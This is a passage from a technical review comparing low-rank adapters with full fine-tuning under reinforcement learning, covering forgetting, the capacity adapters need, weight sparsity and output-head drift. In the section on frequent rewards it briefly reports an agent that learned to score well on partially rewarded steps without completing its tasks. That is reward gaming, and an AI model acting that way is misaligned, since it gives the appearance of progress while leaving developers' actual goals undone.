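| PPO with direct copying | 1 million | 91 | 74 |
| PPO with the fading KL penalty | 1 million | 93 | 77 |

With the penalty, PPO needed half as many steps to reach the same performance. Starting from the copying adapter was less effective. In scenes that required different movements, it succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 67% for ordinary PPO. Poyarkov and colleagues suggest that an adapter closely fitted to the demonstrations is harder to change with reward. Leaving the penalty on throughout also reduced success, from 93% to 86% in familiar scenes.

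These results come from one model, one benchmark and one or two training runs per method, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. They do show that a robot can learn a lot from reward when only an adapter is trained. They provide little evidence about the effect on pretrained knowledge, because the study didn't include a fully fine-tuned model for comparison or test the trained models on questions about images.

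### Learning one robot task after another

In *Simple Recipe Works*, Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026) tested forgetting more directly. They used reinforcement learning to train robot models on one task at a time, without returning to earlier tasks. They froze the base weights and trained a rank-32 adapter with GRPO. They measured forgetting as the average drop in a task's success rate after the model learned later tasks.

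On LIBERO-Spatial, a set of simulated tasks about where objects are, average success rose from about 57% to 81%, and forgetting was only 0.3 percentage points. Success on related tasks the model had never trained on rose by 5.6 points. The approach also worked with other robot models and simulators, and on a sequence of 30 tasks. Methods designed to prevent forgetting mostly made results worse. One that penalized changes to important weights reached only 66% success, because it also held back learning.

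The researchers then removed one part of the recipe at a time:

| Version | Final success (%) | Forgetting (points) | Change on untrained tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with LoRA | 81.2 | 0.3 | +5.6 |
| Supervised training instead of reward | 29.9 | 78.7 | −50.4 |
| Training all weights, without LoRA | 7.3 | 40.9 | −51.5 |
| A small network with 12 million weights | 13.1 | 11.4 | −56.2 |

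Supervised training can push a model towards demonstrated actions that it would almost never have chosen, which requires large changes to the model. Reinforcement learning works on actions the model tries, so its behaviour tends to change gradually. Hu, Shim and colleagues note that earlier studies of text models found less forgetting with reinforcement learning, but that in their own experiments it wasn't enough without the adapter.

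The run without LoRA seems to have trained badly as well as forgotten. It ended at 7.3% success on the tasks it was supposed to learn, far below where it started. Rank doesn't explain the difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning, because a rank-512 adapter forgot only 0.6 points even though the average rank of its changes was close to that of full fine-tuning. Hu, Shim and colleagues point out that full fine-tuning changed some layers much more than others. But by one measure of total size, its changes were also about 10 times as large as the adapter's, so full fine-tuning with smaller steps might have done much better.

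To explain why a large network helps, they measured how much the new task's gradient falls on weights that matter for the old tasks:

$$E_F(g)=\frac{\sum_d f_d\,g_d^2}{\sum_d g_d^2}$$

Here g_d is the new task's gradient for weight d, and f_d estimates how sensitive the pretraining tasks are to that weight, scaled so that the largest value is 1. The score would be 0 if all the gradient fell on weights with no effect on the pretraining tasks. It was 0.02 for the robot model, which has 7 billion parameters, and 0.16 for the small network. This fits the idea that a large network has more room to learn without interference. The scaling makes the comparison uncertain, though, because a single unusually sensitive weight in the large network would lower its score.

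Luo and colleagues' vision-language models did forget under GRPO, but their tasks differed more from one another than the robot study's, which all involved a simulated robot handling objects. The robot study also measured pretrained ability by success on more robot tasks, so it doesn't show whether the models could still answer general questions.

New robot tasks probably interfere with earlier robot tasks much more than with answering questions about charts, because the robot tasks share similar images and instructions but require different movements. This could explain why supervised training caused 78.7 points of forgetting, while VLM2VLA's adapter, which also learned from supervised data, lost little. VLM2VLA tested for forgetting on question answering, which differs greatly from moving a robot.

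Pretraining seems to help models recover skills as well as keep them. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) studied π0 and another robot model, GR00T, using imitation learning with a trainable backbone. The models' resistance to forgetting depended on replay. Without any old data, forgetting was between 56 and 76 points. With 20% of the data from each earlier task, it was close to zero. With 2%, it was about 10 to 20 points, compared with 40 to 50 for small models without pretraining.

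To find where the forgetting happened, the same paper combined parts of π0 from before and after it learned a new task. Pairing the newer backbone with the older action head hurt the old task more than pairing the older backbone with the newer head, so most of the loss came from changes in the backbone. But when retrained on a task it seemed to have forgotten, π0 regained its best performance in 6% to 11% of the original training steps, compared with 33% to 187% for a small model without pretraining.

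## How few parameters language-model reinforcement learning needs

Robot developers who froze a whole backbone often lost most of the robot's ability, while those who trained an adapter did much better. Language models seem to need even fewer trainable parameters. On maths problems, reinforcement learning can work with a rank-1 adapter, and sometimes with only a few hundred trainable parameters.

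### Rank 1 on maths problems

In September 2025, John Schulman and the AI company Thinking Machines compared adapters with full fine-tuning in *LoRA Without Regret*. They used reinforcement learning to train the base model Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and on MATH, a harder set. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. They chose Llama because Qwen models were pretrained on data that improves their maths, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning added.

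For each setting, they tried a range of learning rates, which control the size of each update. The best rank-1 adapter run reached the same peak accuracy as the best full fine-tuning run, within the noise. They then trained Qwen3-8B on a larger set of harder problems. Models with adapters of different ranks improved at almost the same pace as the fully trained model, and all of them learned to backtrack and check their work.

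The best learning rate for an adapter was about 10 times the best rate for full fine-tuning, in both supervised and reinforcement learning. Schulman and his colleagues have no adequate explanation for the ratio. A developer who reuses the full fine-tuning rate may wrongly conclude that the adapter lacks capacity.

The adapter also has to cover the transformer's MLP layers, which process each token separately and hold most of the weights. Adapters on the attention layers alone did worse than those that included the MLP layers, including in reinforcement learning on MATH. The number of parameters doesn't explain this, because in supervised training an attention-only adapter with 250 million parameters did worse than an MLP-only adapter with 240 million. One possible reason is that the largest layers have the most influence on the early course of full fine-tuning, so an adapter that skips them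 can't imitate it.

Adapters also reduce computation. For an N-by-N matrix, full fine-tuning takes about 3N² multiplications per token: N² to compute the output, N² to pass the gradient back and N² to find the gradient for the weights. An adapter of rank r replaces the last of these with much smaller calculations, for a total of 2N² + 6Nr. With N = 4096 and r = 16, that is about 67% of the multiplications in full fine-tuning.

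### Counting the bits

Thinking Machines expected small adapters to be enough because of an argument about information:

1. A policy-gradient update multiplies S, the change in weights that would make the run more probable, by the advantage, which is the run's reward minus a typical reward. The training program can calculate S without knowing the reward, so only the advantage carries information about what the developer is rewarding.
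2. If each run ends with a single pass or fail, the advantage carries about one bit.
3. The MATH training used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so it supplied about 320,000 bits.
4. A rank-1 adapter for Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters, and earlier experiments suggest that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter.

The adapter therefore has room for nearly 20 times as much information as the rewards supply. The first two steps amount to an inequality. If G is the update and R is the unknown reward function, then

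$$I(G;R\mid \text{history})\;\le\;H(\mathrm{Adv})$$

The left side is the information the update carries about the reward function, and the right side is the entropy of the advantage, which measures how unpredictable the advantage is.

A pass-or-fail result supplies at most one bit of information, and only when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1%, each result supplies about 0.08 bits on average, and a model that never succeeds learns nothing.

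The argument shows that the adapter can store enough information, but not that it can make the right change. Suppose the best policy requires one of two full-rank changes to a weight matrix, and the reward reveals which. Learning which change is needed takes only one bit of information, but no rank-1 adapter can make either change. The argument therefore doesn't establish that a useful rank-1 change exists or that training can find it, but the maths experiments provide evidence for both.

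The inequality also covers only information about the reward function. When a model solves a maths problem, it writes the whole run itself, so the reward is the only information from outside. An agent also reads search results and error messages, which affect S even when a mask excludes them from the loss. Its updates can therefore carry information about the environment that the one-bit limit does not cover.

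Schulman and his colleagues say that the limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods, and that an algorithm trained to predict observations could learn far more from each run. Agents trained on both reward and world modelling may therefore need larger adapters.

### Rewards at every step

Many agent tasks give feedback along the way. Suppose an agent receives a pass or fail after each of 50 steps, and training calculates a separate advantage for each one. The limit rises to 50 bits per run, so 320,000 runs could supply up to 16 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the rank-1 adapter can store only 6 million bits, while a rank-3 adapter could store 18 million. By this estimate, training with rewards at every step would need a somewhat higher rank, but still a very low one.

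Written feedback could supply much more information than a numeric score. *LLM-as-a-Coach* (2026) calculates that a score from 1 to 10 carries at most about 3.3 bits, while 1,024 tokens of text could carry up to about 17,600. If each of 320,000 runs supplied that much new information, a model would need nearly 3 billion parameters to store it all. Real feedback is repetitive and carries far less, so this figure is an upper bound.

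Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *SRPO*, tested an adapter with a reward for every token. The model reviews a finished attempt and writes a short note on what went wrong. The same model, with the note added to its prompt, then scores each token of a new attempt written without the note. A token's reward is

$$r_t=\log\pi_T(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)$$

where π_T is the model with the note and π_old is the model without it. The reward is positive when the note makes the token more likely. On the 2024 AIME, a hard maths contest, a rank-128 adapter scored 71.7% and full fine-tuning 73.3%. The contest has only 30 problems, so the gap is about half a problem.

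This is a weak test of the bit-counting argument because the model may receive little new information. The scores give detailed instructions, but they come from the model's own knowledge and the outcome of an earlier attempt. Liu and colleagues compared the adapter with full fine-tuning only on maths, although they also trained agents to shop online, do simulated household tasks and fix software.

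Agents can also learn the wrong thing from frequent rewards. *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes training a rank-32 adapter with reinforcement learning on 363 long tasks. In a check of four attempts per task, the agent fully completed only 16.8% of tasks at least once, so it would have learned nothing from a pass-or-fail reward on most of them. Partial credit gave a nonzero reward on 82.7%. The developers first rewarded partial runs separately, but the agent learned to do well on those parts instead of finishing the task, so they went back to a single reward for the whole run. Such agents may therefore receive only a few bits of information per run, even when the developer could measure much more.

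### Thirteen parameters

A rank-1 adapter still has millions of parameters because it needs two vectors for every weight matrix. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, removed this minimum with a method called TinyLoRA:

$$W'=W+U\Sigma\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{u}v_iP_i\Big)V^{\top}$$

U, Σ and V come from the singular value decomposition of W, which splits W into separate directions and ranks them by size. TinyLoRA keeps only the largest directions, usually two. Each P_i is a small, fixed random matrix, so the only trainable numbers are v₁ to v_u. All the layers can share these numbers, so a developer could train a single number for the whole network.

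Reinforcement learning with GRPO on GSM8K raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 76% to 91% with the base weights frozen and only 13 trainable parameters. With 120 parameters, accuracy reached 95%. Supervised training with the same numbers of parameters reached only 83% and 84%, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times as large to match reinforcement learning.

Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training needs more trainable parameters than reinforcement learning because a worked solution doesn't show which of its features matter, so the model has to learn its phrasing along with its method. In reinforcement learning, updates from features that don't affect the reward tend to cancel out over many attempts.

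The adapter's thirteen 16-bit parameters hold 208 bits. The training included up to 90,000 attempts (7,500 problems, four attempts at each, three passes through the data), so the rewards could have supplied hundreds of times more information than the adapter could store. Most of the ability must already have been in the frozen model. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and training only had to change the style of its answers, for example by making them longer.

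Their other results support this explanation. For harder problems, they used another team's training recipe, under which the same untrained model scored 88.2% on GSM8K. Part of the rise from 76% to 91% may therefore have come from learning how to present answers. The table shows scores in percent under that recipe, and the average covers six sets of problems.

| Parameters trained | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | Average |
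|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 64.6 | 3.3 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 74.6 | 16.0 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 76.6 | 16.7 | 53.2 |
| 100,352 | 92.8 | 78.0 | 16.7 | 54.6 |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 78.2 | 20.0 | 55.2 |

Training 13 parameters produced about two-thirds of the average improvement from full fine-tuning, and training 196 produced 87%. The remaining improvement can be harder to get. Qwen2.5-7B-Math, a version specialised for maths, rose from 37.2% to 55.0% with an adapter of about 100,000 parameters, but reached 59.5% with full fine-tuning. On the AIME, it scored 30% with the adapter and 40% with full fine-tuning.

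The results also depend on the base model. Llama barely improved with fewer than five parameters, and Qwen generally needed about a tenth as many parameters as Llama to do equally well, possibly because it had seen similar problems in pretraining. Larger models needed fewer trainable parameters than smaller ones to come close to their own best performance. Morris and colleagues limit their conclusions to maths. A task that requires facts the model never learned would be a much harder test.

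### Sparse changes of nearly full rank

If such small changes are enough, full fine-tuning might make only small changes too. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after reinforcement learning with no weights frozen. Only about 5% to 30% of the weights had changed, compared with 85% to 94% after supervised training. But the changes from reinforcement learning had more than 99% of the maximum possible rank, which seems to conflict with the success of rank-1 adapters.

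A change can affect few weights and still have full rank. If training changes every weight on the diagonal of a 4096-by-4096 matrix and no others, it alters one weight in 4,096, but the change has full rank because each altered weight connects a different input to a different output.

Rank also counts directions without regard to their size. Suppose a change has one direction of size 1 and 4,095 others of size 0.001. Its rank is 4,096, but the largest direction accounts for 99.6% of its squared size. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a way to test whether the small directions matter. The test keeps only the largest direction of each matrix's change, scales it up to the size of the whole change and adds it to the base model. *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026), which uses the same method,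 reports that earlier work found the resulting model reasons almost as well as the fully trained one.

Rounding probably explains much of the sparsity. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights receive a nonzero gradient at each step. But models usually run in bfloat16, where a weight changes only if the update is larger than roughly 1/256 of its value. A weight of 0.02 would need an update of about 0.00008, but a typical reinforcement learning step is about 0.000003. The training program keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which small steps can add up, but most steps don't immediately affect the model's calculations. Miahi and Belilovsky also cite Shenfeld and colleagues' finding that the sparsity disappears when training uses 32-bit numbers throughout.

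Rounding can also raise the rank of a weight change. A change with rows (4, 2) and (2, 1) has rank 1, because the first row is twice the second. If rounding removes the 1, the rows become (4, 2) and (2, 0), and the rank is 2. So after rounding, a low-rank change to a large matrix could look both sparse and nearly full-rank.

Rounding may not be the whole explanation. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning tends to avoid the weights that contribute most to a matrix's largest singular directions, and that low precision exaggerates this pattern without causing it. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the share of changed weights grows as training continues.

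The fact that 70% to 95% of weights seem unchanged therefore doesn't show that most of the model's knowledge is safe. Mukherjee and colleagues tested freezing those weights. They identified the weights that full training had changed, went back to the starting model and trained only those weights. Every weight ended within 0.0001 of its value after full training. On a set of maths problems, the restricted model scored 72.2% and the fully trained one 69.8%. Freezing most of the weights didn't lower the score, but it also prevented almost none of the changes full training would have made.

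### When the adapter's design matters

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, found much larger differences between adapters. They used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to write long solutions, and averaged its scores on six sets of maths problems.

| What training could change | Average score (%) |
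|---|---|
| Nothing (the starting model) | 40.5 |
| All weights | 44.9 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 40.5 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 43.9 |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 42.5 |
| DoRA | 46.6 |
| VeRA | 40.7 |
| IA³ | 22.3 |
| MiLoRA | 18.0 |
| PiSSA | 0.2 |

DoRA, which adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately, did best. VeRA, which keeps random matrices fixed and trains only scaling factors, barely improved the model. Yin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning needs some minimum capacity and that developers should stop using ordinary LoRA for it.

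The learning rate makes that conclusion doubtful. All the methods used a rate of 0.00001, and Yin and colleagues tried lower rates for LoRA but no higher ones. If adapters need about 10 times the rate of full fine-tuning, LoRA may have learned too slowly. Rank 16 also beat rank 32, which suggests that differences of a point or so are noise. With a 7-billion-parameter model, LoRA scored 54.8% and DoRA 55.0%.

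The starting model may also explain why rank 1 failed here, although 13 parameters worked for Morris and colleagues. If much of their improvement came from longer answers, a model that already wrote long solutions would have had less room to improve.

PiSSA's failure is too large to be explained by noise. It moves the largest directions of each pretrained matrix into the adapter and freezes the rest, so training can overwrite the part of the matrix that usually matters most. Yin and colleagues think this conflicts with reinforcement learning's tendency to avoid those directions. MiLoRA starts from the smallest directions, but its training drifted towards the largest ones and also failed. A developer who wants to protect pretrained knowledge should check what an adapter method freezes, because the matrix PiSSA freezes is not the original one.

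### Freezing some of the layers

Developers can also choose which layers to train. In *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) divided a vision-language model into early, middle and late thirds and froze one third at a time during reinforcement learning. They scored the model on vision, alignment and reasoning. The vision score counts questions the model answers correctly with the image but not when a black square replaces it. The alignment score counts questions it answers correctly whether it is given the image or a written description. The reasoning score uses maths problems without images.

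| Frozen during reinforcement learning | Vision | Alignment | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34 | 21 | 26 |
| Nothing | 33 | 29 | 34 |
| Early layers | 35 | 31 | 36 |
| Middle layers | 25 | 29 | 38 |
| Late layers | 30 | 27 | 34 |

With the late layers frozen, the model still gained the full 8 points in reasoning and 6 of the 8 points in alignment. These results don't support Li and colleagues' conclusion that freezing those layers eliminates the gains. The clearest loss was in vision when the middle layers were frozen.

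Scores on three standard benchmarks are inconclusive, because ordinary reinforcement learning raised two of them by less than 2 points and lowered the third by about 4. Freezing the early layers seems to have done little harm, but the other layers may be able to compensate whichever third is frozen.

### Multi-step procedures

The strongest evidence against small adapters comes from supervised training. In *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*, Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) taught models to follow procedures for booking travel, troubleshooting Zoom and handling insurance claims. Each procedure is a branching flowchart, but the models saw only example conversations and had to infer the rules. Another language model acted as the customer, and a judge model scored each conversation from 1 to 5. The table gives the scores for carrying out the procedure correctly.

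| Procedure | Steps in flowchart | LoRA, rank 32 | LoRA, rank 128 | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 14 | 2.54 | 2.10 | 4.11 |
| Zoom | 14 | 3.99 | 4.14 | 4.50 |
| Insurance | 55 | 1.90 | 2.10 | 4.47 |

On the Zoom and insurance tasks, the adapters scored an average of 0.8 to 2.2 points below full fine-tuning across all five of the judge's criteria. In the travel task, the adapted models finished at least 95% of conversations but often skipped decisions or left out required information. The gaps were smaller with a second judge model, but full fine-tuning still scored higher in every comparison.

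Dennis and colleagues think procedures need high-rank changes. They found that the best rank-128 approximation would capture only 43% to 51% of the squared size of the changes made by full fine-tuning. But the changes from reinforcement learning also have nearly full rank, and small adapters can still perform as well, so the size of the part an adapter leaves out doesn't show how much that part matters.

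The training settings may explain some of the gap. Dennis and colleagues set α to twice the rank, so the adapter's scale stayed at 2. Under Thinking Machines' rule, it would have fallen from 2 at rank 16 to 0.25 at rank 128. Because the learning rate was the same at every rank, early updates were probably about eight times as large at rank 128 as at rank 16. This could be why higher ranks did worse on travel. Dennis and colleagues argue that another learning rate wouldn't have helped, because the loss on new conversations had already reached its lowest point and begun to rise. But smaller steps might have led to a different solution.

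The loss was misleading on travel, where the rank-32 adapter predicted the words of new conversations better than full fine-tuning (a loss of 0.81 compared with 0.89) but was much worse at following the procedure. This weakens another of Thinking Machines' findings, that adapters match full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized supervised datasets, because that comparison measured only the loss. The reinforcement learning result doesn't have this problem because it was based on whether answers were correct.

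### Long agent tasks

Very little published work compares adapters with full fine-tuning when reinforcement learning trains a language model on long tasks with many turns. Yin and colleagues leave multi-turn tasks to future work. The survey by Li and colleagues cites a study in which adapters matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning of LLaMA-7B with human feedback, but the model was trained to give chatbot responses rather than complete long tasks. In Hu, Shim and colleagues' robot experiments, the adapter did far better, but full fine-tuning had trained so badly that the comparison is weak evidence about capacity.

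The closest test is *RL Learning with LoRA*, a set of informal experiments by a developer who writes as kalomaze. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model had to keep a list of names in alphabetical order as the user added more over several turns. A rank-1 adapter learned the task, although full fine-tuning stayed slightly ahead. On two harder single-turn tasks, ordering shuffled sentences and solving maths problems, adapters of rank 1 and 4 improved more slowly than those of rank 16 and 64. After 100 steps on the sentence task, all of them still seemed to be improving.

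Some of that gap may again come from the size of the updates. kalomaze divided the adapter's output by the square root of the rank instead of by the rank. By Thinking Machines' analysis, this would make the early updates about eight times as large at rank 64 as at rank 1. A fair test would require finding the best learning rate for each rank and training until progress stopped.

Adapters have done worse in supervised training of agents. *TimeWarp* (2026) reports that adapters of several ranks fell well short of full fine-tuning when web agents learned by imitating recorded runs. The agents trained with adapters tended to stop early with wrong results.

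This matters for reinforcement learning because an agent that never succeeds can't learn from a pass-or-fail reward. For this reason, 3,000 high-scoring runs were collected from a stronger model before the long-horizon agent was trained on reward. If the same small adapter has to learn from both the recorded runs and the reward, it may run short of capacity while copying the runs, even if learning from the reward takes very little.

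## Whether adapters reduce forgetting

A small adapter is often enough to learn from reward on maths problems. Many developers also expect it to protect the rest of the model because it trains fewer parameters. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known support for this idea, though it studied supervised training. Its adapters learned new tasks less well than full fine-tuning but kept more of the model's earlier abilities.

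With any method, a model that learns less tends to forget less. To show that an adapter protects knowledge, a study has to compare models that have learned the same amount.

### Lowering the learning rate instead

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, made that comparison for supervised training. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on maths, coding and instruction following, and Llama-2-7B on maths. They tried a range of learning rates for each method, saved checkpoints during training, and plotted how much each checkpoint had learned against how much it had forgotten. For every adapter checkpoint, there was a fully fine-tuned checkpoint that had learned at least as much and forgotten less. On GPT-2, higher-rank adapters had a better trade-off than lower-rank ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if training fewer parameters reduced forgetting.

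"LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less" (Biderman et al., 2024) compared full fine-tuning and LoRA at one learning rate each. Later researchers could reproduce its result by keeping only the learning rate at which each method learned most. At those rates, full fine-tuning learns more and forgets more than LoRA, but lowering the rate for full fine-tuning reduces both learning and forgetting.

An approximation that Liu, Wang and Zhang use for a different purpose helps explain why the learning rate matters so much. Pretraining usually ends near a minimum of its loss, where the slope is close to zero. If Δθ is a small change in the weights and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the pretraining loss (its curvature), the loss on the old data rises by about

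$$\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^{\top}H\,\Delta\theta$$

Halving every weight's change cuts forgetting to a quarter. It gives up only about half of the early improvement on the new task, because that task's loss has a slope at the start of training. Smaller changes therefore cause less forgetting relative to how much the model learns.

The formula also shows why the number of changed weights is a poor measure of forgetting by itself. Suppose one weight has a curvature of 100, a thousand others have a curvature of 0.01 each, and none of them interact. Moving the first weight by 0.1 raises the old loss by 0.5, while moving the thousand others by 0.1 each raises it by only 0.05 in total.

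Full fine-tuning had its advantage only when it used the same optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) as pretraining. GPT-2 models pretrained with AdamW, the usual choice, did best when fine-tuned with AdamW, and those pretrained with Muon, a newer optimizer, did best with Muon. Plain gradient descent caused much more forgetting for the same amount of learning.

An adapter can still be the safer default. Developers usually choose the learning rate by the score on the new task, and with the rate chosen this way, the adapters generally forgot less than full fine-tuning. But full fine-tuning at a lower rate could have protected at least as much pretrained knowledge, so these experiments are no evidence that this protection requires a low rank.

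### A large loss under reward training

The most striking result in favour of adapters comes from reinforcement learning. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes training Qwen3-14B on maths, then testing it on AIME contest problems in "thinking mode", where the model reasons at length before answering. The adapter run froze the base weights and compressed them to four bits each. Distillation, the other alternative, trains a model to match a teacher model's probabilities.

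| Training | Steps | AIME score | Standard deviation | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.458 | 0.032 | 4 |
| Reward, all weights | 200 | 0.222 | 0.039 | 3 |
| Reward, adapter | 100 | 0.467 | 0.027 | 4 |
| Distillation | 200 | 0.475 | 0.074 | 4 |

Full fine-tuning cut the model's score by about half, far more than the spread between seeds. But the untrained model was also scored on four seeds, so the seeds must be repeated tests of one model rather than repeated training runs. This fully fine-tuned model did get worse, but we can't tell from these results whether a second training run would have done the same.

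The adapter also trained for half as many steps. The fully trained model might not yet have declined at step 100, or the adapter might have declined by step 200. The AIME scores don't measure how much each model improved on its training problems, so they can't show whether the adapter had a better trade-off between learning and forgetting or simply learned less. Verma acknowledges that the comparison doesn't isolate one factor. An adapter run on the larger Qwen3-32B reached 0.525, but without that model's score before training, the figure doesn't show whether it retained its earlier ability.

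Verma thinks the damage came through the output head and the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors. Full fine-tuning changed both layers, while adapter training did not change either. This explanation is possible, but no run tested it by freezing those two layers and training everything else. Full fine-tuning also changed the output head less than half as much as the MLP layers, relative to their sizes.

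In both the full fine-tuning run and the 32-billion-parameter adapter run, no weight changed by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the weights around it. A model can evidently forget a great deal even when its weights change this little.

### What an adapter adds to reward training

Verma's result is surprising because reward training usually causes little forgetting, even without an adapter. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths, science questions and tool use, and the robot model OpenVLA on picking up a can. They trained some models by supervised learning and others with GRPO, using a pass-or-fail reward and no KL penalty. Across dozens of settings, the reward-trained models improved at the new task while their scores on unrelated tests stayed nearly the same. The supervised models reached similar scores on the new task only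 by losing some of their old abilities.

Their explanation is that most tasks have many good solutions, and reward training finds one close to where the model started. They studied this with a small image classifier trained to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, where any digit of the right kind counted as correct. Suppose that for an image of a 4, the original model assigns 60% probability to "4", 10% to "2" and 30% to odd digits. Reward training reinforces correct answers that the model already gives, so it might end with 85% on "4", 14% on "2" and 1% on odd digits. Supervised training on labels that all say "2" might end with 98% on "2", 1% on "4" and 1% on odd digits. Both trained models are right 99% of the time, but the KL divergence from the original model is about 0.78 for the first and 3.25 for the second.

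In the classifier, this divergence on the new task accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the model forgot about a separate task, recognizing clothes. The same curve fitted both training methods. In the language models, the divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. The researchers also tested the size of the weight changes, their sparsity and the rank of the gradient, but none of these predicted forgetting consistently.

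They then worked out which correct labels were closest to the original classifier and used those for supervised training. The resulting model forgot even less than the reward-trained one. Supervised training on answers from a reward-trained model also caused no more forgetting than reward training itself. So reward itself does not protect knowledge, and on this account forgetting depends on how far training has to move the model. A separate comparison of four training objectives suggested that reward training keeps the model close to the original because the model learns from its own attempts, not because wrong answers are penalized.

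The relationship is weaker in other experiments. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that GRPO changed models less than supervised training did and caused less forgetting. But across its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52, so a linear fit would explain about 27% of the variation. Some models with a larger divergence forgot less. Luo and colleagues' results with vision-language models are another reason to treat the rule as a rough guide.

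If the rule is roughly right, an adapter helps under reward training only when it reaches the same performance with a smaller shift in behaviour. Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026) measured that shift as KL divergence in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*. They froze the base weights of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and trained adapters of rank 4 to 128 on grade-school maths. In all three families, KL divergence grew with rank and was about ten times as large at rank 64 and above as at rank 16 and below.

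Their theory says less about this than it seems to. For a simplified network with one layer, they prove an upper bound on the divergence that depends on the rank r through the factor

$$\big(2\sqrt{r}+\sqrt{d}+\sqrt{k}\big)^2$$

where d and k are the height and width of the weight matrix. For a 4096-by-4096 matrix, going from rank 4 to rank 128 raises this factor by only 30%. The bound also contains an exponential that can amplify the difference, but it amplifies it tenfold only when the bound is in the thousands, far above the divergences in the experiments. Some other effect of rank, such as larger updates, probably explains most of the growth.

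The extra movement sometimes came with extra learning. Without a KL penalty, Gemma's accuracy rose from 48.2% at rank 4 to 52.3% at rank 128, while Llama's stayed at about 68%. Part of the result may therefore be a trade-off in which low ranks move less but also learn less.

Rottman and colleagues also compared a rank-16 adapter with full fine-tuning on Gemma. The adapter's divergence stayed about ten times smaller, and adding a KL penalty made much less difference than using an adapter. Full fine-tuning's reward fell to zero without the penalty and was about 3 with it, while the adapter's reward was almost 4 either way. The adapter learned more while diverging less, but a lower learning rate might have prevented full fine-tuning's collapse. All the runs lasted 300 steps and used one seed, and the researchers measured drift on the new task rather than performance on old ones.

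Full fine-tuning also trained badly in Hu, Shim and colleagues' robot experiments. The pattern fits the modest claim that adapters make a badly chosen learning rate less harmful in reward training. It is much weaker evidence that an adapter retains more pretrained knowledge than a full fine-tuning run that goes well.

### The output head

Adapters usually leave the output head frozen, which can account for much of their protection against forgetting. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) continued the pretraining of a small Qwen model on Korean text, with no reward, and measured how much its loss rose on English and code. With a rank-16 adapter and a frozen head, the loss rose by 0.121 nats. When they also trained the head, it rose by 2.820 nats. These increases correspond to average drops of about 11% and 94% in the probability of the correct token.

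This comparison alone can't separate the effect of training the output head from the effect of training more weights, because unfreezing the head added about 136 million trainable weights. But Han and colleagues also ran full fine-tuning with equal numbers of weights frozen in different parts of the model, choosing the weights with the smallest typical gradients in each part. In the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama, freezing 48 million weights in the output head reduced forgetting by 37%, compared with 0.4% for the input embeddings and 2.9% for the rest of the network.

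The reason lies in how the head learns about words it never sees. It has a row of weights w_t for every token t. If h is the activation reaching the head, y is the correct token and p_t is the probability that the model gives to t, the gradient for that row is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t}=\big(p_t-\mathbf{1}[t=y]\big)\,h$$

The bracketed term subtracts 1 when t is the correct token. A token that never appears in the Korean text is never correct, so every training step makes it slightly less likely. The gradients that do this are tiny, but Adam optimizers, including AdamW, divide each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients plus a small constant ε. A weight with tiny gradients that always point the same way therefore moves almost as fast as a weight with large ones.

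Raising ε for the head alone stops most of this drift. For a weight with a typical gradient of 5 × 10⁻⁸, the default ε of 10⁻⁸ leaves the step at 83% of its full size, while an ε of 10⁻⁴ reduces it to 0.05%. With the adapter and the released head, this change removed 91% of the forgetting and let the model learn more Korean than in any other adapter run.

The ordinary adapter with a frozen head compared poorly, forgetting 12% less than full fine-tuning but learning 27% less. Its low rank did reduce forgetting somewhat, separately from the frozen head, at the high learning rates that adapters use. At the adapter's learning rate, TinyLlama's loss on old data rose by 5.13 nats when everything except the head was trainable, and by 0.062 nats with an adapter. At full fine-tuning's normal learning rate, freezing the head alone removed 47% of the forgetting.

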